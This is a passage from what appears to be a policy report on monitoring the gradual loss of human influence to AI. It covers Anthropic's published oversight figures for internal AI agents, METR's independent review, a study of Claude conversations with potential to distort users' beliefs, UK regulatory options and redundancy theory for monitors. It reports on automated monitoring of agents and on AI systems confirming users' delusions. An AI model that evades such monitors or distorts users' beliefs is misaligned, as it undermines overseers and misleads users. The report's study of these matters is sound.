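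Anthropic also published figures on supervision. In August about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, went to a person. This ratio is one of the few published figures on how much checking people do, and a body monitoring human influence would want the same figure from banks and government departments. The ratio doesn't show whether the oversight works, since the automated reviews may filter the transcripts well.

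Outside reviewers can improve on a company's own account. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk report from February 2026 and concluded that the company's survey of model use was weak evidence about overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. For a later assessment, METR interviewed staff and analysed internal data, which Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR also found that the company's public risk report from August understated the acceleration.

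Readers can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that the details could help competitors to speed up too. His reason may be good, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR accepts no payment for these assessments, but the companies give it access to their models and credits for using them.

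Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor its published metrics. This would make one company's figures more trustworthy, but it wouldn't give anyone the right to demand such figures from other companies. According to *When AI Builds AI*, published by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, public information on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases.

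### A study of disempowerment in conversations

Companies' records can also show how individuals use AI. *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It treats a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that they hold false beliefs about it, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment.

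A small Claude model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger Claude model then rated the rest on a four-point scale from none to severe. Severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those on software development.

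The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude wrote. They found such signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

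Rating errors could bias the figures in the other direction. The researchers found that over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings. But this test counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreeing, and the headline figures depend on the distinction between them. Small errors also matter more when events are rare. The 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that would produce about 750 false cases, or two-thirds of the total.

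The researchers' prompts are public, so outsiders can try them on conversations that people volunteer but can't rerun the study on the original sample. Privacy rules limited even the researchers to single conversations, so the study can't show whether a few people account for most of the severe cases or whether anyone becomes more dependent over months.

Its evidence on trends comes from conversations that users had left feedback on. Moderate or severe potential became more common in this group between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kinds of people who leave feedback may have changed too. Users also rated conversations with such potential more favourably than average. If that holds generally, a monitor that relied on user satisfaction surveys could miss the problem or even record it as an improvement.

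Anthropic publishes an open dataset from its Economic Index, which tracks what people use Claude for and includes results by US state and occupation. In November 2025, Anthropic found that people on Claude.ai were again using it more often to help them with tasks than to do the tasks for them. The previous report had found the opposite. Outsiders can reanalyse the data, but they have to accept Anthropic's classification of the conversations, and the data cover only Anthropic's customers.

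### Adoption without control

The existing agencies were quick to start measuring business use of AI. The Census Bureau was asking firms about it within a year of ChatGPT's release because it already had a survey, a sample and experienced staff, whereas a new observatory might still have been hiring. Executives, workers and AI developers have since supplied evidence that a single business survey would have missed.

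The agencies haven't agreed on what counts as using AI, though this was probably the easiest thing to agree on. Eurostat's survey shows that a central body can get many countries to ask the same questions while national offices keep doing the fieldwork. No central body does this for the American surveys or the companies' measures.

A common definition still wouldn't show how much control people keep. Suppose a bank starts using AI to recommend which loan applications to refuse. The Census Bureau would record one more firm using AI, just as it would if the bank used AI only to write adverts. A financial supervisor might test the recommendations for discrimination, and the software's developer might have a log of them. To learn whether loan officers still make the decisions, somebody would need to combine these records and find out how often the officers overrule the software. Laws limit how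 far agencies can pool such data, and no agency is responsible for finding this out.

The adoption figure will also become less useful as it rises. By the Atlanta Fed's measure, 78% of the American workforce is already at firms that use AI. Once the figure nears 100%, it can barely rise further, but people's control over AI systems could still change a great deal.

The Census Bureau could ask firms how often staff reject or change an AI system's recommendations. A fall in that rate would be ambiguous, because either the system could have improved or staff could have stopped checking it. To tell these apart, a regulator could have experienced people redo a sample of decisions without seeing the AI's recommendations. If they often disagreed with decisions that staff had approved, the staff were probably not checking carefully. The Bureau can reach enough firms for the survey, and a regulator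 can often demand the files for the review, so existing bodies could share this work if somebody gave them a common plan.

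## The United Kingdom: existing regulators or one AI oversight body

In March 2023, the British government published a white paper, a statement of policy that often precedes a law, which left AI to existing regulators. These included the Health and Safety Executive, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), according to BusinessCloud. Each would apply the same five broad principles, such as fairness and transparency, to AI in its own field. The government called this approach "adaptable", according to Computer Weekly's *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute*.

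The government planned to do some of the work centrally, though. It would monitor how well the arrangement worked, assess risks that cut across sectors, and look for new ones. It had rejected a single regulator but accepted something close to a single monitor, so the plan amounted to a hub-and-network model.

In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics in public office, concluded that the UK didn't need a new AI regulator and that one would inevitably overlap with the existing regulators. But it doubted that those regulators could cope without guidance, so it wanted a central body to find the gaps between them and advise both regulators and ministers, as Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI “regulatory assurance body”* reports.

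### What became of the central monitor

By November 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had set up a Central AI Risk Function. Markson (2023) reports in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the new AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, would send the function up-to-date information about the most advanced systems. Saqib Bhatti, then a minister in the department, said in a written answer of February 2024, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that the Central AI Risk Function kept a register of AI risks, monitored them, and identified who in government was responsible for each.

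Finding an owner for each risk works well for something like AI-assisted tax fraud, which the tax authority can act on. It works less well when the evidence spans several domains. If wages, tax receipts and welfare payments together show that the state depends less on its citizens, no single department has caused the problem or can fix it. Bhatti said the science department, which hosted the team, would itself be responsible for measures that cut across government, so such a risk would probably have ended up there.

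When also asked how many risks the register contained, the department replied that it had promised in the white paper to publish the register and would begin in spring 2024, according to Parallel Parliament. It is unclear whether it did, or what staff and budget the team had. An unpublished register might still help officials, but outsiders couldn't use it to check whether the government was looking for a slow loss of human influence.

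The team also depended on other departments' goodwill. The Government Digital Service's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* encourages departments to keep a central log of AI risks and share it with the team, but does not require them to. Departments with embarrassing logs have the most reason to withhold them.

In 2026 the government abolished the science department. The department's official page, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, lists the Cabinet Office, a business department and a culture department as its successors, but doesn't identify the risk team's new home. Even if the team survived intact, it had to change employers within about three years of its creation. Governments often rearrange departments, so the change need not reflect dislike of the team's work, but a monitor of slow changes needs to keep the same records for much longer than three years.

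### The areas that no regulator covers

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that studies data and AI, warned in 2023 that the white paper would leave AI "only partially regulated". Existing regulators don't cover every area that uses AI, and the institute gave policing and central government as examples of the gaps. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025), the institute added that recruitment, employment, benefits and tax administration have no regulator of their own.

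A gap in these areas matters because employers decide through recruitment whether they still need people, and the state makes many of its decisions about individuals in benefits and tax. The data-protection and equality regulators work in these areas, but each looks for breaches of its own law. According to Computer Weekly, lawyers at the data-rights agency AWO, commissioned by the institute, found that those laws often fail to protect people there or give them a way to seek redress.

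*Regulating AI in the UK* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023) recommends exploring an "AI ombudsman" who would support people affected by AI and give regulators a better view of what was happening. The second purpose is a form of monitoring. A regulator that waits for complaints learns little from people who don't know which regulator to approach. An ombudsman could collect their complaints and pass them on.

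### How the regulators judged themselves

In early 2024 the government asked the main regulators to publish their plans for AI and describe their capabilities. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, a law firm's commentary, reports that the regulators told MPs on the Commons science committee they were "well-placed" to respond to AI in their sectors. The committee was less sure, and asked ministers to report to Parliament every three months on whether the approach was working. It also welcomed a government plan to check whether regulators needed new powers.

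The regulators gave a less comfortable account two years later. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) records a February session with Ofcom, the EHRC and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law. By then at least 13 regulators had duties involving AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The witnesses warned that legal powers alone would not be enough and asked for closer cooperation and more money; the EHRC's budget had been flat. Even so, they preferred a coordinating body to a super-regulator that would replace them.

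Regulators have reason to sound capable when the alternative is a rival body, and poorly resourced when a committee asks about funding. Both can be true, because a regulator can understand its industry well and still lack the staff to inspect the software that industry uses.

Four of the regulators, the CMA, the ICO, Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), already coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. A House of Lords committee called the forum "a small step" and found that nobody had overall charge of the regulators' objectives, according to the IET's *Peers call for major revamp to digital regulation in fast changing sector*. The forum's members have since shown that they can act together. When Meta launched its AI agent Muse in Britain, the CMA reminded businesses that consumer law applied, Meta made its terms fairer to consumers, and the other three regulators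 issued statements, as Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* describes. However, the launch of a famous product is among the easiest events for the four regulators to notice, and at least nine regulators with AI duties don't belong to the forum.

The same round-up reports that the FCA has opened an AI Spotlight Observatory, a website that describes 150 uses of AI in finance with examples from more than 200 organisations. A general observatory would have struggled to gather these examples without the FCA's contacts and knowledge of the industry. However, the FCA designed the site to help firms adopt AI responsibly and spot opportunities. Its examples can show that a bank uses AI to detect financial crime, but not how often staff across the industry overrule such systems.

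### The proposal for a single body

In July 2024 the government told Parliament that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful AI models. More than two years later it had introduced no such bill, as Rijo (2026) points out in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, called for a bill and for a single, independent oversight body established by law.

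The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) followed over a year of work, with more than 70 written submissions and ten sessions of oral evidence. It describes software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause and profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities. The committee found that many regulators deal with some AI harms but that "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI". It also objected that developers can pass liability to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses are often less able to spot or prevent the harm.

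The committee argued that no organisation has systematic powers to monitor and assess AI risks across the economy, according to Mondaq's legal commentary on its report, *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. The AI Security Institute tests models but can't demand access to them. The committee suggested that a dedicated body could recognise when separate incidents point to a systemic problem and then coordinate a response.

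For example, suppose a hospital, a bank and a city council all run advice services on the same language model, and an update makes it give confident but wrong answers. Each organisation's regulator or ombudsman receives two complaints and reasonably treats them as isolated mistakes. Someone who saw all six complaints and knew the services shared a model would have good reason to examine the model. Better funding for the regulators wouldn't solve this unless they also compared their complaints.

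According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the new body would take people's concerns about AI, keep a public record of incidents and investigate. It would also test high-risk systems before anyone could use them, take dangerous ones off the market, punish companies that broke its codes of practice, and order remedies for individuals. The committee also wanted to keep the AI Security Institute, give it its own legal basis, and require developers to submit powerful new models to it.

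### The case for the existing regulators

A witness to an earlier inquiry argued, in evidence published by the UK Parliament, that existing regulators may be best placed to design any new rules, because a language model that writes poetry carries different risks from one that recommends medical treatment. A medical regulator already knows which errors injure patients and how doctors tend to use advice. A new central body would have to hire people with this kind of knowledge for medicine, banking, broadcasting and every other field.

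Existing regulators could also act sooner. The CMA could apply consumer law to Muse at once, while a new body would first need an act of Parliament, premises and staff. The ICO told the Joint Committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) warn in *AI & Human Rights*, a law firm's analysis, that a single regulator could lack specialist knowledge and impose the same rules on industries that use AI in very different ways.

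However, expertise doesn't help where a regulator has no remit. Ofcom has indicated that misinformation and discriminatory content online fall outside its powers unless they amount to crimes. Sector knowledge is also less useful for examining a general-purpose model that many sectors share. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, and 13 regulators could hardly each hire a team that size to test the same few models. The case for a central body therefore looks stronger for testing models than for judging what happens when a nurse or a loan officer uses one.

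Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future* proposes a compromise in which a central body, established by law, would convene the sector regulators, make sure they had enough resources, and fill the gaps between them. The body would still have strong regulatory authority, including powers over those regulators. The regulators who gave evidence in February wanted coordination, but it is less clear that they would welcome a body that could direct them.

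### The government's answer

A government update on AI policy, published a week before the committee's report, listed no bill on the most advanced AI. In its formal reply to the committee, due by 14 November 2026, the government did not commit to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a legal basis for the AI Security Institute, according to the Society for Computers & Law. The government said it would keep the current framework under review.

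The government also plans to strengthen the centre through a Cabinet committee on AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of Commons committees question the prime minister, that he would create and chair it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also called for humans always to retain control over AI systems and for developers to report incidents quickly. A Cabinet committee can make departments cooperate, which the risk team apparently could not. But it is a poor substitute for a monitor that publishes data, because its members are ministers with departments to defend and they usually deliberate in private.

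Another committee of MPs then asked for a narrower regulator. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, deals mainly with the safety of the most advanced models. The committee found no mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses. It wanted a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, with the power to halt dangerous training or suspend services.

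### Does one regulator mean one monitor?

The Joint Committee gave several reasons for its proposal, and they don't all support a central monitor.

| Problem the committee identified | What a central regulator could do | What a central monitor could do without powers to punish |
|---|---|---|
| Developers pass liability to the businesses that use their systems | Enforce new duties on developers | Record how often it happens |
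| People don't know where to complain | Take complaints and order remedies | Take complaints and pass them on |
| Nobody can stop the release of a dangerous system | Stop it | Warn about it |
| Existing regulators lack money and expertise | Pool specialists | Share its analysis with them |
| Nobody has the powers to look for patterns across the economy | Look for them and act on them | Look for them and publish them |

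Solving most of the problems requires a body that can compel or punish. Only the last problem is almost as good a reason for a monitor as for a regulator, and even the 2023 government, which didn't want a single regulator, accepted it. Someone persuaded by the ICO's evidence could therefore oppose the committee's regulator and still support a central monitor.

In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, asks for a single regulator to set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules. Combining these jobs would let the regulator collect useful records as it approves systems and investigates complaints, spare companies from answering the same questions twice, and allow whoever discovers a problem to act on it the same day.

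But the body would also judge its own decisions. Suppose it approves a program that recommends which families a council should investigate for neglect, and five years later its data suggest that social workers have stopped questioning the recommendations. To publish that finding, the body would have to admit that it had approved the program on mistaken assumptions. The business committee's plan avoids much of this problem. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, the AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits.

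Parliament can give a monitoring body the power to demand information without the power to punish anyone for what the information reveals. Britain's air accident investigators work in roughly this way. They can require evidence but don't assign blame, and the aviation regulator decides what to do about an unsafe airline. A similar arrangement for AI would address the best argument for combining monitoring with enforcement, which is that monitors need access. The AI Security Institute depends on companies' cooperation, and in 2024 MPs were worried by suggestions that it couldn't test some models before their release.

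The Joint Committee designed its body to protect individual rights, which is a narrower aim than tracking human influence. Like Alesvia's planned tracker, the body's public record of incidents would probably miss a loss of influence that causes no incidents. For example, officials in a benefits office might approve every recommendation while the recommendations are mostly right and nobody complains. To detect such a loss, a monitor would need regular samples of ordinary decisions as well as reports of bad ones.

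One of the committee's legal proposals would help with this by making clear, in the rules on automated decisions, that having a person nominally take part in a decision (a "human in the loop") isn't enough to count as meaningful human involvement. If regulators defined what does count, a monitor could use the same test in a bank, a police force and a tax office. Without such a test, an official who clicks "approve" 300 times an hour would count the same as one who reads every file.

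The existing regulators could supply many of those samples, but only from the fields they cover. A central monitor that relied entirely on them would receive the least evidence about recruitment, benefits and tax. It would have to collect data in those fields itself, and for benefits and tax it would need a legal right to see the government's files.

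## When several monitors detect more than one

Britain's regulators mostly watch different fields, so they rarely catch each other's mistakes. Martin Landau, a political scientist, argued in 1969 that having a second regulator watch the same field is often not a waste of money, though a finance minister might well see it as one.

Landau's *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) begins with a flight that had rudder trouble. The pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft, which Landau called "a very redundant system". A part is redundant in this sense if other parts could do its work.

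Landau thought that government needed redundancy too. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* quotes his argument that nobody could detect the errors of an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts". Suppose only one office measures the labour share, and it wrongly counts some profits as wages. Nothing in its figures would reveal the mistake, and nobody would have another series to compare them with. The Census Bureau's question about AI was in nearly this position until surveys of workers gave much higher figures.

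Landau also wanted organisations to try competing approaches separately, as in an experiment, because otherwise they couldn't tell which one worked. For monitoring, this means a second agency has to collect or analyse something for itself. If it only republishes the first agency's figures, it will repeat the first agency's mistakes.

### Overlap and division

Engineers already had the mathematics, and the basic result needs only multiplication. *On the Construction of Minimally Redundant Reliable System Designs* (1961), for instance, presented a general theory of building highly reliable systems from less reliable parts.

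Suppose three agencies watch the same trend, and each has a 30% chance of missing it. If the misses are independent, meaning that one agency's miss doesn't change another's chance of missing, the chance that all three miss is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. The chance that at least one detects the trend is therefore about 97%, compared with 70% for one agency. In general, if each of n independent monitors misses with probability m, all of them miss with probability mⁿ.

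The 30% and the other probabilities used here are only illustrations, because nobody has measured how often an agency would miss a loss of human influence. *Duplicative Delegations* (Marisam, 2011), an article about American agencies with overlapping powers, uses a similar example from the political scientist Jonathan Bendor. If one braking circuit in a car fails one time in ten, two independent circuits fail together one time in a hundred, and three fail together one time in a thousand.

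Suppose one agency watches wages, another household incomes and a third tax receipts, as in the earlier example of a cross-domain signal. If the signal shows only when all three agencies report their part, and each has a 70% chance of doing so, the chance of detecting it is 0.7³, or about 34%. A single body that watched all three fields and had a 70% chance of noticing the pattern would be about twice as likely to detect it.

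The number of agencies and their competence are the same in both examples, but detection falls from 97% to 34%. Spreading a task across agencies creates overlap only if their mandates include the same things. Most existing regulators don't watch the same things, so someone who cites Landau in favour of leaving AI to them has to show that they would.

The comparison may overstate the single body's chance of detection, since it would probably know less about wages than a labour statistician does. But it could miss the pattern nearly two times in three and still match the three specialists. For the specialists to reach 70% together, each would need an 89% chance of reporting its part. Their 34% also depends on somebody always putting the three reports together. If that happens only half the time, their chance of detection falls to 17%.

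Dividing the monitoring among agencies reduces the chance of detection less when fewer reports are needed to reveal the pattern. If any two of the three reports were enough, the chance would be 78%. If any one were enough, it would be 97%, the same as with overlap. So the case for a central body depends on how many losses of influence are cross-domain signals, which has to be learned from evidence rather than from the formulas.

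Governments can also divide the work by field and assign two agencies to each field. If the agencies work independently, the chance that at least one of them reports its field's part is 91%, and the chance of getting all three parts is 0.91³, or about 75%. This is slightly better than the single body, but it takes six agencies. In *Redundancy in Task Assignments and Group Performance*, Zajonc and Smoke studied a similar trade-off when they looked for the best way to share out a list among a group so that at least one person recalls each item. If everybody has to learn the whole list, they may have too much to remember, but if only one person learns each item, nobody else can supply it when that person forgets.

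A formal model in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) supports a single body for a different reason. An organisation with competing missions performs worse because its staff are unsure which goal comes first, but it can still do better than separate organisations if the missions involve tasks that need coordination. Combining wage, welfare and tax data seems to need such coordination, though the model's motivating cases were American oil and housing regulators.

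### Failing together

The 2.7% figure assumes that the agencies' misses are independent, but in practice they often share a cause. Let b be the share of each monitor's misses that comes from a cause common to all of them, and suppose it is 20%. With m at 30%, the common cause makes all three monitors miss 6% of the time. The other 24 percentage points are independent, so they make all three miss only 0.24³, or 1.4%, of the time. The chance that all three miss is therefore about 7.4%, nearly three times the 2.7%. The general formula is bm + ((1 − b)m)ⁿ, an approximation that works well when misses are fairly rare.

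Adding monitors can't bring the chance that all of them miss a case below 6%, because the common causes affect the new ones too. A fourth monitor would reduce that chance from 7.4% to 6.3%. Halving the share of misses that come from common causes would reduce it to 5.0% with only three monitors, so it would usually be better to make the existing monitors more different from each other than to add another similar one.

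A less accurate monitor can be the better addition if it misses things for different reasons. Suppose a government already surveys businesses about AI and has a 30% chance of missing a trend because managers don't know what their staff do. Adding a second business survey that fails in exactly the same cases leaves the chance at 30%. Adding a survey of workers that misses the trend half the time, but for unrelated reasons, lowers the chance to 15%.

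This creates a problem for the hub-and-network model, because if the hub's definition leaves something out, every member leaves it out. The hub could reduce this risk by letting some members keep their own measure alongside the common one. American intelligence agencies have had both problems, with information divided among them before September 11 and an error shared across them before the Iraq war.

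### False alarms and the Challenger launch

Monitors can also report a loss of influence that isn't happening, and politicians might well stop listening to them as a result. If each of n independent monitors has a probability f of raising a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With three monitors and f at 5%, this is about 14%. Over ten years in which nothing was wrong, three monitors would have a 79% chance of raising at least one false alarm, compared with 40% for one monitor.

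A government can limit false alarms by waiting for several monitors to agree, but it will then miss more real losses:

| Rule for sounding the alarm | Chance of missing a real loss | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor, acting alone | 30% | 5% |
| Any one of three monitors | 2.7% | 14% |
| At least two of three monitors | 22% | 0.7% |
| All three monitors | 66% | 0.01% |

Requiring two of the three monitors to agree is better than relying on one in both respects, as long as the monitors overlap and are independent. It also makes an alarm more believable. If there is a one in ten chance that a real loss is under way, an alarm from a single monitor would be correct 61% of the time. With three monitors, an alarm would be correct 43% of the time if any one of them could raise it, and 92% of the time if two had to agree.

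Engineers call an arrangement parallel when any one part is enough to produce a result, and serial when every part has to work. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended Landau's theory to cover both kinds of error and applied it to NASA before and after it lost the space shuttle Challenger. NASA could err by launching an unsafe shuttle or by keeping a safe one on the ground. If every reviewer must approve a launch, the structure is serial for launching, so unsafe launches become rarer and needless delays more common. It is also parallel for stopping a launch, because one objection is enough.

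Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts that 34 people in three locations prepared on the evening of 27 January 1986 to discuss the next morning's launch by telephone. The overnight forecast was 22°F (−5.5°C). Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, objected to launching, but NASA went ahead. Challenger exploded 73 seconds after lift-off with seven people aboard. According to Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, the immediate cause was the decision to launch in cold that impaired the O-rings, which sealed the booster joints.

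If a single objection had been enough to stop the launch, the engineers would have prevented the disaster, but NASA would also have postponed other flights that would have been safe. The engineers did detect the danger, but NASA lacked a rule that gave their warning enough weight. A government that sets up several monitors of human influence would likewise need to decide in advance what to do when only one of them raises an alarm.

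A different rule might not have been enough if Vaughan (1996) is right about the Challenger launch. For *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she spent ten years on the records and introduced the idea of the "normalization of deviance", in which an organisation gradually comes to treat warning signs as normal. She rejected the account given by the official inquiry and the press, which blamed managers who knowingly overrode the engineers to keep to the schedule. If the people who review launches share lowered standards, another reviewer from the same organisation would add little, because their errors would have a common cause.

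Jones traces the problem further back, to the Apollo programme, when managers stopped the risk analysis because its estimates of the chance of a fatal accident were high enough to alarm the public. The shuttle's designers therefore accepted a high risk without knowing how high it was. A new reviewer in 1986 could have asked for the missing analysis but would have had none to read. Historians and engineers disagree about what went wrong with Challenger, so the case is more useful for illustrating how these failures work than for proving that one structure is safer.

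### Whether more monitors try less hard

An agency that knows two others are watching the same trend may put less effort into watching it. With the same illustrative numbers, three independent monitors still do better than one careful monitor that misses the trend 30% of the time, as long as each of the three misses it less than about 67% of the time (0.67³ is about 0.3). For two monitors, the limit is about 55%. Slack effort would have to more than double each agency's chance of missing the trend before three agencies did worse than one careful monitor, although the government would be paying three agencies for much less than three agencies' worth of protection.

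Shepperd (1993), in *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups*, reviewed research on why people put less effort into group work. He attributed it to people seeing no value in contributing, not believing that their contribution affects the result, or feeling that contributing demands too much of them. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, similarly argued that the effort people put into checking for errors depends on how reliable they think the other checkers are. Each monitor could publish its findings under its own name before seeing the others' results, so that everyone could tell which monitors had missed something.

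Scott Sagan, a political scientist, thought that these effects could be strong enough to make redundancy backfire. After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that more guards could mean less security. He gave three reasons:

- Common-mode error: each new guard is another person who might secretly be working with the attackers, and one such insider could defeat the whole force.
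- Social shirking: guards may relax because they expect their colleagues to be alert.
- Overcompensation: managers who feel safer may take bigger risks.

All three could affect monitoring. An agency that joins a shared database could corrupt everyone's data, and an office could skip a check because it assumes another office does it. Overcompensation is harder to see in the detection formulas. A government that trusts its monitors to warn it in time might hand decisions to AI systems faster, so the danger could grow even as detection improves.

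Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards affect each other's performance but questioned Sagan's numbers. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. If one alert guard is enough to stop an attack, the force is 84% effective with two guards, 83% with three, 56% with five and 0% with six.

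Bunn changed one assumption, so that each new guard reduced everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level instead of by 15 percentage points. The force's overall effectiveness then peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines slowly. If each new guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by only 5%, the force's effectiveness soon approaches 100%. Bunn pointed out that nobody had published data showing which curve is right, but he found Sagan's version less plausible because so many facilities use large guard forces. Those facilities' managers could all be wrong, since they have very few real attacks to learn from.

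More people can also make each person more effective. Some American guards said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and Bunn expected a larger force to be more willing to fight. A larger force can also require two people to be present for critical tasks. A single traitor could be disastrous among five guards facing three attackers, but would matter much less among 20. Similarly, an official with an unwelcome finding may be more willing to publish it if another agency has found the same thing.

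Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and added guards to it. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Common-mode error made the system backfire. Shirking made it inefficient and worsened the effect of common-mode error. Overcompensation didn't make the system backfire, but it made it easy for a common-mode error to do damage. These results suggest that someone designing a set of monitors should worry about shared causes of failure before shirking by agencies, but they come from a model of guards and depend on how the model represents them.

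Unlike guards and their employers, an agency and the politicians who oversee it may want different things. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, modelled this as a game in which a political principal, such as a parliament, chooses how many agencies should do a task, and the agencies choose their policies or how hard to work. Redundancy can help the principal when the agencies' goals differ from its own. It helps less if even one agency has similar goals, and several agencies may then achieve less than one would, because each leaves the effort to the others.

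For example, a parliament may suspect that a business ministry, a technology regulator and a government digital office would all prefer to find that people are not losing influence. It would then have reason to ask more than one of them to investigate. But if it trusts its statistical office to look hard and report honestly, asking a second agency as well might only lead the office to put in less effort. Ting also found that redundancy can be unnecessary if the principal can take an agency's job away. That threat is a poor substitute for a second monitor of human influence, because a government could use it to punish an honest finding as easily as a careless one.

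### Agencies that divide what the law duplicates

Even where the law gives two agencies the same job, they may not both do it. Marisam found that American agencies commonly avoid using powers that duplicate another agency's. The Environmental Protection Agency defined "pesticide" narrowly enough to leave pesticide-treated food packaging to the Food and Drug Administration. The Federal Railroad Administration dropped proposed workplace safety standards because they repeated those of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA also shares responsibility for worker safety at nuclear plants with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and by agreement the commission handles radiation and other nuclear risks while OSHA handles the rest.

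Under these agreements, agencies with overlapping authority divide the work. The statutes give two agencies oversight of hazards to a nuclear plant's workers, but in practice each mostly leaves the other's hazards alone. Each is therefore less likely to catch what the other misses than someone who read only the statutes might expect.

Sometimes both agencies review a project, but one relies on the other's judgement on some questions. The Army Corps of Engineers agreed to defer, as far as the law allows, to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission on whether a proposed pipeline is needed and what the alternatives are. If the commission got either question wrong, the Corps would probably get it wrong too.

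Marisam gives several reasons for this behaviour. Officials fear publicity about waste, want to stay on good terms with other agencies, and find it easier to motivate staff who have a task of their own. Congress and the White House also press agencies to avoid duplication. Monitors would face most of these pressures, and a statistical office looking for savings would find it easy to cut a survey that resembles another agency's.

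Marisam thinks it is usually best to avoid duplication, because an agency that repeats another's work has less time for its own. He makes an exception for dangers that are catastrophic or irreversible. Several American agencies gather intelligence on terrorism, for example, and two departments must agree before some species lose their protected status. Gradual disempowerment would belong in this group if it is as hard to reverse as those who warn about it fear. For such dangers, he advises Congress or the White House to order the duplication explicitly, so that agencies don't mistake it for an accident and remove it.

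His evidence concerns regulators, who can leave a firm unable to comply when they set different safety rules. Monitors don't create that problem, since two surveys can disagree without harming anyone. But overlapping surveys still burden the people who have to answer them. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, studied partnerships between government and private contractors in China and found that redundancy was associated with higher compliance costs. Firms might resent a second AI survey for similar reasons, and if fewer of them replied, both surveys would get worse.

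A cheaper option is to put two teams inside one agency. The US Department of Energy keeps three laboratories that work on the safety and reliability of nuclear weapons, and Marisam argues that this provides some of the benefits of redundancy without having to coordinate several departments. A statistical office could have two teams analyse the same data in the same way. They would share a director, a budget and probably a data source, so they would be better at catching mistakes in the analysis than at resisting pressure from a minister.

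A government also cannot assume that its existing overlaps are in useful places. Doran (2011), in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, reports that the American government had 80 programmes for economic development and 47 for employment and job training. He attributes such overlap largely to congressional committees, which gain influence by creating programmes in each other's territory. This kind of overlap will be greatest where committees compete, and there may be none in a field that no committee wants.

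### Putting numbers to the formulas

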